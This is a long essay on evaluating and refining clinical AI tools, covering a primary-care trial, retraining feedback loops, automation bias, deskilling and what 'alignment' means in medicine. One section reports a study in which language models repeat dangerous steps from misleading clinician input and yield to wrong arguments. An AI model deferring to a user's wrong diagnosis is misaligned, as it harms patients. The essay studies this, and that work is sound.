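The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers chose its size to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but few changes to primary care halve the failure rate. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% with the same power would take more than 30,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

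Fourteen days may also be too short to measure some benefits. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose whose clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, where she heard signs of a heart defect that a specialist later confirmed. Had she sent him home, he might well have got over the cold and been counted as a success. Nobody can tell from one story how often this happens, but the trial was poorly suited to measuring this kind of benefit.

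The control group may also have benefited from the tool, which would make it look less effective than it is. The trial began at the same clinics four days after the earlier rollout ended. Unless the researchers kept the same groups, about half the control officers had probably just used AI Consult for up to 11 weeks, and results from the rollout suggest that clinicians learn from it. Officers in the two groups also worked side by side and could share advice.

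The tool may still not help patients in any way that matters to them. The trial makes a large effect on treatment failure unlikely, and patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

### Better notes or better care

The process measures were more favourable. The panel of family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated the AI group's notes higher. Those notes had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34).

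The simplest explanation is that clinicians made better decisions and wrote them down. But clinicians with AI Consult could copy its suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have been rating GPT-4o's writing. A treatment plan that advises a follow-up visit looks better than one that doesn't, even if the clinician never tells the patient to come back.

The researchers found little change in the specific decisions they checked. Clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever or avoiding unnecessary malaria drugs, and they diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% in the control group. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so they could have missed a real improvement. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group (4 to 25 cents), which suggests that treatment did change.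 That saving is more than the 4 cents per patient that the model cost to run. However, the researchers hadn't planned this analysis and made many comparisons, so it needs repeating.

To tell whether care has improved or only the notes have, researchers need information from outside the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable design, used at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic then examined the same patients, so they could tell whether a well-written plan was wrong. They assessed the plans without knowing which had been revised, and laboratory tests provided a further check.

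### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel considered only 28.4% of these responses justified. Even if it judged every refusal unjustified, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed at least some of the advice. So the panel seems to have thought that clinicians who followed some of the advice should usually have followed more. If it was right, much of the tool's possible benefit never reached patients.

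Coaching might have helped in the 2025 rollout, when Penda coached clinicians, praised those who used the tool well and showed each of them how they compared with colleagues. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use the tool, because the researchers wanted to measure its effect in routine care. The two studies therefore tested somewhat different things, and a hospital that installs a similar tool without coaching should expect a result closer to the trial's.

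### What the refinements contributed

Both studies, like the trials of note-drafting assistants, compared clinicians with and without the tool, so neither can isolate the effect of clinicians' feedback.

The nearest thing to evidence that Penda's refinements to the tool helped is that the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month of the rollout to 12.7% in the main period, after the refinements. But coaching began at the same time and clinicians had had a month's practice, so any of the three could be responsible. The confidence intervals also overlap, and the reduction in errors involving tests got slightly smaller.

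The two versions' safety records don't settle the question either. Reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of version 1's answers, while the trial's panel judged 4.2% of version 2's red alerts unsafe or inappropriate. But different people reviewed the two versions, and the first group judged long answers to clinicians' requests while the second judged short warnings about serious problems. The base model had also changed, from the August 2024 release of GPT-4o in the 2025 study to the May 2025 release in the trial.

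Penda could still find out what some of the refinements achieved with fairly little effort. It could run the launch-day prompt and the refined prompt on the same stored notes, using the same release of GPT-4o, and have physicians judge the alerts without knowing which prompt produced them. This would test the changes to the prompt, such as those concerning alert thresholds and tests the clinics lack. The green tick, the timing of alerts and the faster responses affect how clinicians behave, so to test them Penda would have to randomly assign clinicians to the old or new design, with the same coaching for both groups.

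## How learning from clinicians can make a tool worse

Feedback from clinicians can make a tool worse. An edit that adds information missing from the model's source material can teach the model to invent facts, even if the edit is correct, and some of clinicians' edits and advice are wrong. Clinicians also change the data a tool learns from whenever they act on its advice, and those who comment on a tool may not be typical of its users.

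### Models that repeat a clinician's mistake

The best evidence that clinicians' errors can pass into a tool's output concerns what clinicians type while using it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested some models at several reasoning settings, making 21 versions in total.

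Each version of the model worked through each case 20 times under each of three conditions: the case alone, the case with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and the case with a misleading list. The misleading list omitted the correct diagnosis, and its next steps were ones an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take, some of them dangerous. The prompt told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

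Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and all 21 versions improved. Part of that gain probably came from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. Misleading input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 versions. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%.

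In another experiment, a simulated clinician argued with the model about its final diagnosis. The table shows how often the model changed its diagnosis when it was wrong and the clinician was right, and how often it did so when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible alternative.

| Model | Change in accuracy after misleading input | Gave way to a correct argument | Gave way to a wrong argument |
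|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | −17.2 points | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 points | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% |

The models that accepted correction most readily were also the easiest to mislead. GPT-4o, which lost the most accuracy, is the model behind AI Consult. This may help explain why AI Consult's first version sometimes approved wrong treatments that clinicians had already written down. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and later ones may be harder to mislead.

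A simple remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. In the three models tested, this restored the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input, though it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Another is to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. Models then repeated an average of 5.3% of potentially fatal steps, down from 32.1%, but this filter also removed about a fifth of the useful steps. For models whose answers are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before the clinician enters an opinion.

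### From one conversation to the model's weights

These experiments didn't change any model's weights, so each mistake affected only one conversation. The experiments therefore don't show that training on clinicians' feedback makes models less accurate. A mistake in the training data could affect every later patient, but training pools many clinicians' judgements, so one doctor's mistake usually has little influence.

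Mistakes that many clinicians share are more dangerous. Suppose that 60% of doctors prescribe an antibiotic for a sore throat that is probably viral. A model fine-tuned on their notes would learn to give the antibiotic a probability of about 0.6. If it always writes the most probable option, it will recommend an antibiotic for every such patient. If only 30% of doctors prescribed one, a model trained the same way would not recommend it for any of these patients.

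The experiments bear on training indirectly. According to Lopez and colleagues, much of the models' tendency to agree comes from training designed for consumers. If clinicians also rate answers more highly when the answers agree with them, training on those ratings will make the problem worse. A doctor might enter a wrong diagnosis and click thumbs up when the model repeats it. The developer would then appear to have two opinions in favour of the diagnosis, although the model had only copied the doctor's.

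To prevent this, developers can store the model's answer before giving it the clinician's opinion. They can also check corrections against evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a throat swab, or ask a second clinician to judge the case without seeing the first one's answer.

### When a successful alert looks like a false alarm

A tool that changes care also changes the records that developers may later use to retrain it. Researchers call this a feedback loop, although the "feedback" here is the patient's recorded outcome, not a clinician's comment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a loop as self-negating when people's reaction to a prediction prevents the predicted outcome.

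Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with the same combination of fever, fast pulse and falling blood pressure. Without early treatment, 200 of them develop sepsis, and early treatment halves that number. A risk model sends an alert when the predicted risk is at least 12%, and staff treat every patient it flags. Each January, the developer retrains the model on the previous year's records.

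| Year | Predicted risk | Alerts | Patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 20% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 20% | 1,000 | 100 |

In year 1 the records contain 900 apparent false alarms, including 100 for patients whom the alerts saved from sepsis. The retrained model therefore estimates the risk at 10%, so the alerts stop, and 100 more patients develop sepsis in year 2.

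Retraining on all the records since the start only delays the problem. The predicted risk falls to 15% after the first year, then falls more slowly, and the alerts stop after five years. Clinicians' comments could do the same damage without retraining, because nurses who see nine in ten flagged patients stay well may reasonably ask for a higher alert threshold.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

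In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) ran the first detailed simulation of such a loop in healthcare, though theirs worked in the opposite direction. They considered a model that predicts death in intensive care. If doctors believe a wrong prediction of death and give only palliative care, the patient may die, and the prediction will then look correct in the record.

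Adam and colleagues used about 31,000 real intensive-care stays and changed the recorded outcome to death whenever the model wrongly flagged a survivor and the doctor trusted it. When doctors always trusted the model, it wrongly flagged a growing share of survivors with each update. In one test its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, hardly moved, because the feedback loop raised patients' scores without changing their order much. A model not updated since 1997 did better than one updated every year with the altered records. The researchers describe this as a worst case, and the damage was smaller when doctors sometimes overruled the model.

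In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the self-negating kind of loop with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly predicted would live. Using a model for kidney injury also spoiled the data for a death model they built later, because preventing kidney injury prevents some deaths.

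In the 2022 preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, the model's specificity averaged 0.60 over repeated retraining if it had no effect on care. The average fell to 0.48 when staff prevented just 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, and to 0.41 when they prevented 50%. It is odd that preventing ten times as many deaths lowered specificity by only another 0.07.

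One likely reason is that the simulation also changed 1% of the model's correct predictions of survival into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model rated them safe. If about a tenth of patients died, this would alter roughly as many records as preventing 5% of the predicted deaths. The simulated neglect may therefore account for much of the loss, so the result is weak evidence that a little successful treatment ruins a model.

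The two simulations also gave different results for the simplest remedy, leaving affected patients out of the new training data. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing exactly the false records. Vaid and colleagues dropped the patients whose predictions staff had acted on, which helped but didn't restore specificity. A developer can't assume that either result will hold at a particular hospital. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the researchers' advice to simulate the planned updates at each site first.

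### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A prediction can also become more accurate because the tool harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for people near the end of life. The hospital treats only patients whom a model predicts will live at least six months. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, but these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help most.

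The figures in this table are invented. The hospital has 100 patients of each type and used to treat all of them.

| | Before the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 | 25 |
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 70 | 70 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Fifteen more patients die within six months, yet the model appears to have improved, because the deaths widen the survival gap between the two groups and make the outcome easier to predict.

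You can't interpret a change in AUC without knowing how doctors treated patients before the tool was introduced. In the radiotherapy example, everyone had received treatment, and the rise in AUC was a sign of harm. If nobody had received early treatment for sepsis, a fall in AUC after the alerts began could be a sign of benefit. These rules come from a simplified setting with two types of patient, where doctors previously treated either all of them or none.

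van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. In the sepsis example, a predicted risk of 20% followed by sepsis in 10% of patients is what success looks like. A developer who automatically retrains whenever calibration slips could undo that success, even under a change plan that the FDA has authorized.

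### Finding out what would have happened without the tool

To retrain safely, the developer needs to know how many flagged patients would have fallen ill without the alert. A sensible start is to record every alert, whether the clinician saw it, and what they did and when. Penda, for example, couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the red alerts for the infant who died. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid recommending that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions. Such a log shows which outcomes the tool may have changed, but not what they would have been without it.

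The developer can estimate flagged patients' untreated risk of sepsis by withholding some alerts at random. If the software withheld alerts for 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients, about 20 of those 100 would develop sepsis, compared with about 90 of the other 900. The developer would learn that the untreated risk is around 20%, give or take about 8 points, but about ten more patients would develop sepsis than if every alert had been sent.

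Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that withholding a tool's alerts from some clinicians becomes hard to defend once clinicians rely on the tool as part of standard care. It is much easier to defend while nobody knows whether the alerts help, as when Penda ran AI Consult silently for half its clinicians.

Researchers can get similar information from changes to the threshold, without deliberately withholding anything. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes a patient with a predicted risk of 12%, who would receive treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Comparing similar patients from before and after the change gives an estimate of the treatment's effect, though mainly for people near the threshold. The method assumes that clinicians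 can't adjust what they enter to get the treatment they want.

Developers can also model treatment explicitly. Simply adding "received antibiotics" as a predictor may backfire, because doctors give antibiotics to sicker patients and the model may learn that antibiotics raise the risk. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate the treatment's effect separately and use it to correct the tool's apparent accuracy:

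share of alerts that were right = share of flagged patients who fell ill + (cases prevented per patient ÷ share of patients flagged)

Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients are among 10,000 at the hospital. Early treatment lowers their risk by 10 percentage points, and the share of all patients who receive it rises from zero to 10%. The tool then prevents 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 cases per patient. The corrected share is 0.10 + 0.01/0.10 = 0.20, which is the true risk without treatment.

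In simulations, this method's estimates stayed close to the true accuracy, while the uncorrected share of correct alerts was off by about 65% when treatment became much more common. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. A developer who thought early treatment lowered the risk by 5 points would get 15% instead of 20%. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's sepsis model updates its score every 15 minutes.

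### Feedback from enthusiasts

Most clinicians give little feedback. At Penda, for example, they left most of AI Consult's answers unrated. Low response rates do little harm if the clinicians who respond are typical, but often they aren't, as with the early adopters who commented on Hyperscribe.

Suppose 100 clinicians each see 100 drafts. Twenty are enthusiasts, who like 95% of the drafts they see and rate half of the drafts they see. The other 80 like 70% and rate one draft in 20. Overall, the clinicians like 75% of the drafts, but 88% of the ratings are thumbs up, because the enthusiasts supply 1,000 of the 1,400 ratings. If half of the other 80 then stop using the tool, the share of ratings that are thumbs up rises to 91%, although the tool hasn't changed.

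The enthusiasts also have too much influence on refinements, because they are a fifth of the users but give 71% of the ratings. If a developer trains on these ratings, the next version will suit the enthusiasts' habits and may drive more of the other users away.

Developers can correct for this by asking a random sample of clinicians about a random sample of outputs, and by contacting people who have stopped using the tool. Developers can also follow the same clinicians over time, so that clinicians leaving doesn't look like the tool improving. Weighting the ratings by group would recover the 75% in this example, but only because the drafts each group rated were typical of the drafts it saw.

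### Errors that clinicians stop noticing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A related problem, automation complacency, is relying too much on a system because it has been right before. Either could explain why doctors in the 2025 simulation sent patients faulty AI-drafted replies. But that study had no group working without AI, so it can't show how many of the errors came from trusting the software and how many from haste.

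High agreement between clinicians and a tool is similarly ambiguous. Poursoltan and colleagues note that the clinicians may be relying on the tool appropriately or too much.

Automation bias can make a refinement look better than it is. Suppose a documentation assistant makes 10 serious errors per 100 notes and doctors catch eight. After a refinement it makes six, but doctors have come to trust it and catch only three. Corrections have fallen from eight to three, which looks like a large improvement, but the errors left in patients' records have risen from two to three.

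If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the signed notes, the model learns from its own uncaught mistakes. An editorial published with Vaid and colleagues' study warned that language models deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on their own output, according to I.M. Matters. Spot checks of signed notes against the recordings would reveal missed errors.

### Evidence on loss of skill

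Clinicians who use AI for a long time may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but still performed some colonoscopies without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports how often 19 experienced doctors, working without AI, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

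The study wasn't randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

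| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high after they had used the AI as before (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, which is below that range, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though the two studies counted different growths. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their later results are harder to interpret because by then they had over a year's extra practice, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

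Both findings could be true. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. For trainees, the effect could even be positive. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors.

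Loss of skill would weaken feedback as well as care, since a doctor who no longer spots a flat polyp can't report that the tool missed it. As a safeguard, clinicians can record their own judgement before they see the tool's output. The software should withhold that judgement from the model until the model has answered, because otherwise the model may repeat it. The developer could then compare the clinician's first opinion, the model's independent answer and the final decision, and see whether the clinician's view changed after seeing the tool's output. Recording a first opinion takes extra time, so a hospital might ask for it only in a random sample of cases, including those of clinicians who never comment.

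## The difference between a useful tool and one aligned with wider values

Clinicians may find a tool more useful after each round of refinement even if it serves patients no better. Papers on medical AI can obscure this because they use "aligned" to mean at least three different things.

### Three meanings of alignment

A tool fits the workflow if it suits the way clinicians and hospitals already work, delivering its output at the right moment and in the form the next step requires. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on billing and on insurers' advance approval of treatments, uses "aligned" in roughly this sense. It calls a request for approval "aligned" with administrative criteria if the paperwork is complete and accurate, whether or not the patient needs the treatment. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI’s Defining Issue* promises something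 broader, but one of its examples, a tool recommending a therapy patients can't get, is mainly a practical problem.

A tool agrees with clinicians' judgement when its output matches what clinicians would write, choose or rate highly. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) uses "align" in this sense when it compares language models' ratings of answers with clinicians' preferences. The prostate cancer study also uses the word this way in its title, which refers to "aligning" prediction models with clinicians' experience.

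Value alignment, the broadest of the three, concerns everyone a tool affects, including people who gave no feedback. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024) defines alignment as how closely an AI system's behaviour matches human values, which include principles, standards and preferences. *Safety challenges of AI in medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead defines it as adherence to objectives and principles that humans have set. This is a weaker requirement, because a tool that a hospital uses to raise revenue would count as aligned if it met that objective, even if patients objected.

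### A billing assistant that doctors like

US insurers pay more for a visit if the note shows it was complex. An AI assistant could read the draft note and suggest a billing code. For example, a woman comes in about her blood pressure and also mentions her knee. The doctor would have billed level 3, but the assistant suggests level 4, which the note supports. The charge for the same care rises from $100 to $140, and the patient, who pays 20% of it, owes $28 instead of $20.

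In online discussions analysed in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, many clinicians valued documentation assistants less for speed than for complete notes, coding support and the wording that insurers require. But an assistant can fit the workflow and suggest billing codes the doctor agrees with while the patient, who was not consulted, pays more and gets no benefit.

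It is uncertain how much real tools raise bills. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted a documentation assistant at the University of California, San Francisco, with 867 who didn't. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75). US insurers measure doctors' work in these units. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the increase comes to $3,044 a year per physician.

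Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week. If an average visit is worth 1.5 units, those visits account for about two thirds of the increase, and that share reflects more care rather than inflated billing. The rise per visit was 0.04 units, or about $1.30 at the same rates. Holmgren and colleagues couldn't tell whether it came from additional services, more accurate codes or inflated ones. PHTI cites a much larger figure from another health system, $1,004 per provider per month, but that figure comes from a report on the returns from one supplier's product, and the supplier itself distributes the report.

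Higher bills can cost patients more even if every code is accurate, because patients pay a share of each charge and insurers raise premiums when they expect larger claims. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), written for the US Congress, says that employers and taxpayers might also pay more, but that the overall effect on spending is uncertain.

One reasonable defence of the assistant is that more accurate codes could direct money to patients with greater needs and to the doctors who treat them, as PHTI notes. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), the companies that make billing tools blame the billing system rather than AI. They have a point, since a tool that correctly follows bad payment rules will produce bad results. But doctors don't pay the woman's extra $8, so a developer who refines the assistant on their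 approval will never learn about it.

### A cautious adviser that doctors find slow

A hypothetical AI adviser for cancer clinics asks what the patient wants before it recommends anything. One patient is a 79-year-old woman whose lung cancer has spread, and she has told her doctor that she would rather have good months at home than more months in treatment. The adviser sets out comfort care alongside chemotherapy, with the likely effects of each. This takes the doctor an extra two minutes per patient, and doctors rate the adviser poorly.

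The doctors may agree with every recommendation and still dislike the tool because it doesn't fit their workflow. If the developer responds by removing the question about the patient's wishes, the ratings will probably go up, but the woman will be more likely to be offered chemotherapy she doesn't want.

Prompting a model to take more account of patients' stated wishes need not slow it much. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tried six ways of doing this with GPT-5.2. The two that brought its advice into line with those wishes more often added 2.0 and 5.6 seconds per answer. The test used a single heart case and the gains weren't statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence about the delay. In a real clinic, most of the delay would come from the conversation with the patient.

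A slow tool isn't necessarily well aligned with wider values. A question that takes two minutes per patient adds 40 minutes over 20 patients, and the wishes of the people in the waiting room matter too. Someone has to decide how much of their time the question is worth, and doctors' ratings show only what doctors think.

### The argument from expert feedback

There is nevertheless a serious argument that learning from clinicians aligns a tool with wider values:

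1. Feedback brings the tool's output closer to what clinicians would do.
2. What clinicians would do expresses the values of patients and society.
3. The model carries this over to cases that nobody reviewed.

Therefore the refined tool is aligned with the values of patients and society.

If conscientious doctors' corrections teach a medical AI tool their values as well as their medical knowledge, developers can collect those corrections without having to settle any ethical disputes. The argument is tempting because each of its premises is partly true.

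### Whether feedback captures what clinicians would do

Fine-tuning and preference optimization make a model's answers more like those that clinicians wrote or chose. But a clinician comparing two answers may choose the clearer or longer one rather than the one they would act on.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 blinded choices between answers from 13 language models, and also scored answers for harmlessness and accuracy. In the 5,168 comparisons with full data, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one for harmlessness in 46.0% and for accuracy in 39.0%. The paper concludes that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

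The paper's own figures support a milder conclusion. The chosen answer scored lower for harmlessness in only 4.0% of comparisons, and the two answers tied in another 42.0%. When the clinician scored one answer as safer, they chose it 93% of the time (54 out of 58). That rate may be too high, because the same person gave both the scores and the choice and may have adjusted one to match the other.

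Ties on safety still matter for training, because when two answers are equally safe, other qualities decide the choice, and a model trained on that choice learns to favour those qualities. In Elhassan and colleagues' analysis, length, clarity and completeness together predicted choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did (a pseudo-R², a measure of fit, of 0.588 against 0.551). All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups overlap a great deal. Classing completeness as style is also questionable, since an incomplete answer may leave out an important warning sign.

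Results from MedArena, a website where clinicians ask questions and compare models' answers, are more reassuring. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the ranking of 12 models hardly changed when they adjusted for length, formatting and citations (a correlation of 0.96). But clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their choices, and they cited depth and detail in about a third of these and accuracy in only about a fifth.

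Raters don't seem to penalize a model for caution itself. In Elhassan and colleagues' data, whether an answer declined to advise or urged more urgent care explained almost none of the raters' choices. Such answers were rare, though, and the raters weren't under the time pressure of seeing patients. Clinicians giving feedback in a working clinic could well reward speed more, as in the ratings of the invented cancer adviser.

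The first premise holds reasonably well for plain medical errors and less well for everything else. Developers could strengthen it by excluding from the training data any pair of answers that clinicians score as equally safe and accurate.

### Whether clinicians' choices express other people's values

The second premise is most plausible in the consulting room. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard physician who co-wrote the 2024 values paper, chaired an AMIA panel called *How To Put The Missing Human Values Back Into AI*. Its abstract starts from the idea that patients can reasonably assume their doctor shares their goals to some extent. Professional codes require this, and good doctors ask patients what their goals are.

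Doctors and patients often want different things. In a study of diabetes drugs, *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?*, the largest group of patients (31%) cared mostly about what they would have to pay, and no group of physicians had similar priorities. In *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, a paper on advanced pancreatic cancer, clinicians' preferred treatment usually matched the wishes of patients who wanted drug treatment, but much less often matched those of patients who wanted only comfort care. A tool that learned from the clinicians' choices would serve this second group worst.

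Physicians and patients can differ in unexpected ways about which outcomes matter most. In *A desirability of outcome ranking for adults with non-severe community-acquired pneumonia*, 25 physicians and 20 patients ranked nine outcomes, and the two groups differed significantly on seven. Patients minded nausea more than physicians did, and death less. With so few people the details may not hold up, but they would be hard to guess from either group alone.

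Doctors can make up for such differences by talking to the patient, but those who rate answers for a developer usually can't, because the case is a paragraph of text and the patient may not exist. Their ratings then have to rest on their own sense of how much each outcome matters, which may differ from a patient's.

Aligning a tool with society's values is harder still, because neither insurers nor doctors simply represent the public. An insurer that refuses to pay for an expensive drug may be protecting its profits or keeping premiums down for everyone else it covers, and a doctor who advocates for one patient isn't supposed to weigh those premiums.

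### Whether good behaviour carries over to new cases

Suppose a developer collects feedback on 500 cancer cases, and in all of them the patient wants every possible treatment. Clinicians approve when the model recommends chemotherapy. This feedback fits both "recommend what the patient wants" and "recommend the most active treatment". The model could learn either rule, and more feedback on similar cases wouldn't show which. The rules lead to different recommendations only when a patient doesn't want the most active treatment, as with the 79-year-old woman.

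Medical competence itself carries over unevenly between specialties. In Elhassan and colleagues' data, clinicians failed 0.5% of endocrinology answers for harm or inaccuracy, compared with 89.9% of answers about heart tracings. The tracings were images, which the models of the time read badly, so the gap reflects poor image reading more than poor values, but an average over all specialties would have hidden it.

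Some failures don't show up in any single case. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) considers chatbots that people use for psychological support. Over weeks, a chatbot may make someone more dependent on it or strengthen a distorted belief, but each reply looks kind and sensible, so a clinician who rates replies one at a time would approve them all.

Values also change after clinicians have given their feedback. Yu and colleagues point out that shifts in what a society considers right can make a model's recommendations inappropriate, just as changes in disease or treatment can make them inaccurate.

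Expert feedback therefore doesn't prove that a refined tool is aligned with wider values, but it gives some reason to expect the tool to respect values that nearly all doctors and patients share, such as not poisoning people. It gives much less reason to expect alignment where doctors and patients disagree, or where the reviewed cases never revealed a difference between their values.

### The case that usefulness and values can't be separated

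A defender of expert feedback can reply that this distinction is artificial, because a medical tool cannot be made useful first and given values later.

Medical standards are also ethical standards. They require doctors to be honest, respect a patient's refusal, and put long-term health before immediate comfort, so a clinician who corrects a draft to meet them also corrects its ethics. Every treatment threshold weighs one harm against another, and the formula for net benefit includes that weighting explicitly. A developer who lowers a sepsis alert's threshold from 20 to 15 makes a moral judgement that missing fewer infections justifies more unnecessary antibiotics.

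Even choosing a tool on accuracy alone involves such a choice, because it means deciding that nothing else matters. Yu and colleagues use the example of a simple equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test and helps decide who can have a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result for whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was introduced to bring estimates closer to measured kidney function, but critics objected that it treated race as biological and could delay Black patients' access to transplants. A national task force recommended a new equation without race, to balance performance and fairness.

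A tool is useful to a patient only if it helps the patient get something they want. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency. Growth hormone would mean about two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, for little or no extra height. His doctor may think the treatment is not worthwhile, while the boy may want even 2 centimetres. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 consider the case as the doctor, as the insurance company and as the parents, to show how easily a user can steer it towards one party's values. Whether its advice was useful has no neutral answer, because it depends on who was asking.

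This is a strong case, and I see no good reply to its main claim that no medical tool is free of values. But the argument from expert feedback still fails.

Even if every useful tool serves somebody's values, the developer still has to find out whose. The billing assistant mostly reflects the values of the hospital and its doctors.

Decision analysis, which Yu and colleagues want developers to relearn, separates the probability of an outcome from its utility, meaning how much it matters to a particular person. Suppose the boy and his doctor agree that the injections have a 40% chance of adding 2 centimetres, and both put the burden of treatment at 3 points. If the boy values the extra height at 10 points, treatment is worth 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1 to him. If the doctor values it at 5, it is worth 0.4 × 5 − 3 = −1. Their disagreement is only about the value of height, so more medical feedback wouldn't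 settle it.

Researchers can measure utilities with the standard gamble. They ask a person to choose between living some years in poor health for certain and taking a gamble that gives the same number of years in normal health with probability p and death otherwise. They vary p until the person has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.9, poor health is worth 0.9 to that person, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1. The answers can change with the wording of the question, and no voting procedure combines different people's preferences in a fully satisfactory way, so a developer cannot simply look up society's values.

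### Alignment plausibility

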